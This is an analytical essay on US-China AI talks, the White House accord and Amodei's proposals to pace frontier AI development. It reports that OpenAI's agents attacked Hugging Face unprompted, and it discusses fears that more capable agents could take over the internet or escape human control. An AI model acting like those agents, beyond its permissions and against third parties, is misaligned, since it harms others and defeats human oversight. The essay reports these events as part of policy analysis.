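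The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a matching text from China's State Council set out the September agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of both. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House had said the leaders agreed on the new term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

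On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By comparison, the 1963 hotline was operating about ten weeks after Washington and Moscow agreed to it.

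At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi also agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their promise to involve humans in military decisions is wider than the one made in Lima, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), applied it to "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, only to "major military actions". Neither country has an obvious way to check whether the other's officers are making decisions or just approving a machine's. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", so by his account it doesn't restrain the race. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

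### The July letter and the September calls

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. They asked the government to support work on tools that would let countries deliberately pace automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

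In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

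Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

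Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, though a later sale doesn't itself slow research. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November.

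### Trump's answer and the White House accord

The administration had rejected the idea before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". The day after the essay, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He repeated the argument after the September summit, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In many of the race models, a comfortable lead allows a competitor to be careful, but Trump treats the lead as a reason against caution.

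On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers of control:

- companies' own controls on their most advanced models
- internal monitoring
- independent audits
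- oversight by company boards.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's monitoring could do some good, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

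### Beijing's response

Amodei had called for cooperation with China, but he had also asked Washington to stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chinese officials responded mainly to those requests. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Stan (2026) writes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese government saw the plan as a Cold War tactic.

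The objection is understandable, because China would be agreeing to slow down while in second place, with the United States working to keep it there. The Soviet Union had a similar reason for ending the nuclear testing moratorium.

China was more open to talks between governments. Two weeks later, it called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

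### Amodei's November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned the general idea into legislative proposals. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

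A fixed wait slows development more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days and cuts the pace by 43%. If automation shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace by 75%. (The real effect would be smaller, since staff and older models could keep working in the meantime.)

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is plausible for compulsory audits and risk assessments, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies that already have the strongest models. Anthropic would also gain commercially from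 chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the Trump administration supports those controls.

### Would a slowdown help a less careful rival?

People who think AI is dangerous can still oppose slowing down, because if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the dangerous system will still be built, and its builders may care less about safety. Anthropic makes part of this case in its scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and shouldn't squander it. A lead also gives a country time for safety work, and a country that gives up its lead won't have that time later, when its systems are more dangerous. Nor could anyone yet verify that China had slowed down too.

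This argument is good against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a short one. Taken literally, Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" implies an enmity of 1, meaning that a Chinese victory would be as bad as disaster. The tolerated-risk formula can show what follows if the uncertainty about China's finishing time is the same as before and the wait makes the American system safe.

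| Total wait | China 8 months behind | China 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5% | 37% |
| 180 days | 25% | 75% |

The percentages are the highest risk of disaster the United States would accept to avoid the wait. If China is eight months behind, even someone with Bessent's view should prefer one 90-day wait to a 10% risk of disaster. Several waits would use up the lead, unless China also slowed down or depended on copying American models. The argument also depends on China being the less careful country, which China's published rules don't clearly support.

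### Why restraint might serve each side's own interest

The Hugging Face attack came from an American company's models. Beating China would not have prevented it, and more capable agents spreading across the internet would damage both countries, whichever one built them. Each government therefore has a reason to want caution from the other and from its own companies. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

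Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if Amodei is right about the scale of the risk, an agreement among democracies is too narrow. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the two countries pace development without trusting each other, as it did with nuclear weapons. But nuclear verification took decades to develop, while AI companies are talking about timelines of months.

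Self-interest may also give a company less reason to slow down than it gives a country. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, 10% is about 1% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm slows down on its own only if the yearly hazard exceeds the profit growth it would give up, which for a fast-growing AI company could be far more than 1%. A government that took its citizens' lives into account would have much more reason to slow down at the same level of danger.

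### What has changed beyond words

| Form of restraint | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower development | OpenAI paused some training in August and September |
| Delayed deployment | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then released a successor in November |
| Verified limit | None |
| Working channel | Agreed in September, with no public evidence that it works |

Some restraint has occurred, but mostly inside one company and for a short time. It began in August, before the September calls and the Washington summit, after OpenAI's own models attacked another company. Fear of causing an accident seems to have contributed more to this restraint than any understanding with a rival. The other practical change is that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. This doesn't limit development, but it could help the evaluators verify a limit if the companies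 ever accepted one.

The clearest government action on speed was meant to slow China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for both kinds of restriction in September. If the restrictions work, they will slow Chinese development, but the United States will have given up nothing, and China will have no more reason than before to trust an American offer of mutual restraint. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips were still unresolved after the summit.

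### Whether the leaders believe in the danger

Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Each leader's words match his country's position in the race, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, while the leader gains from having no rules. Their statements therefore don't show that Xi is worried and Trump isn't.

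The same problem affects the companies. New York legislator Alex Bores responded to their warnings by noting that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. But OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives. Such actions are harder to dismiss than warnings. People at these companies probably believe in the danger, although they disagree about how large it is.

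Neither president has yet made a comparable sacrifice. Trump's administration suspended two Anthropic models in June, but apparently because of cyberattacks. A government can fear those without believing that AI might escape human control. Xi's belief is harder to judge because the Chinese government reveals little about its decisions. Delaying a leading Chinese model over concerns about losing control of it, or letting foreign evaluators examine one, would be much better evidence than his speeches.
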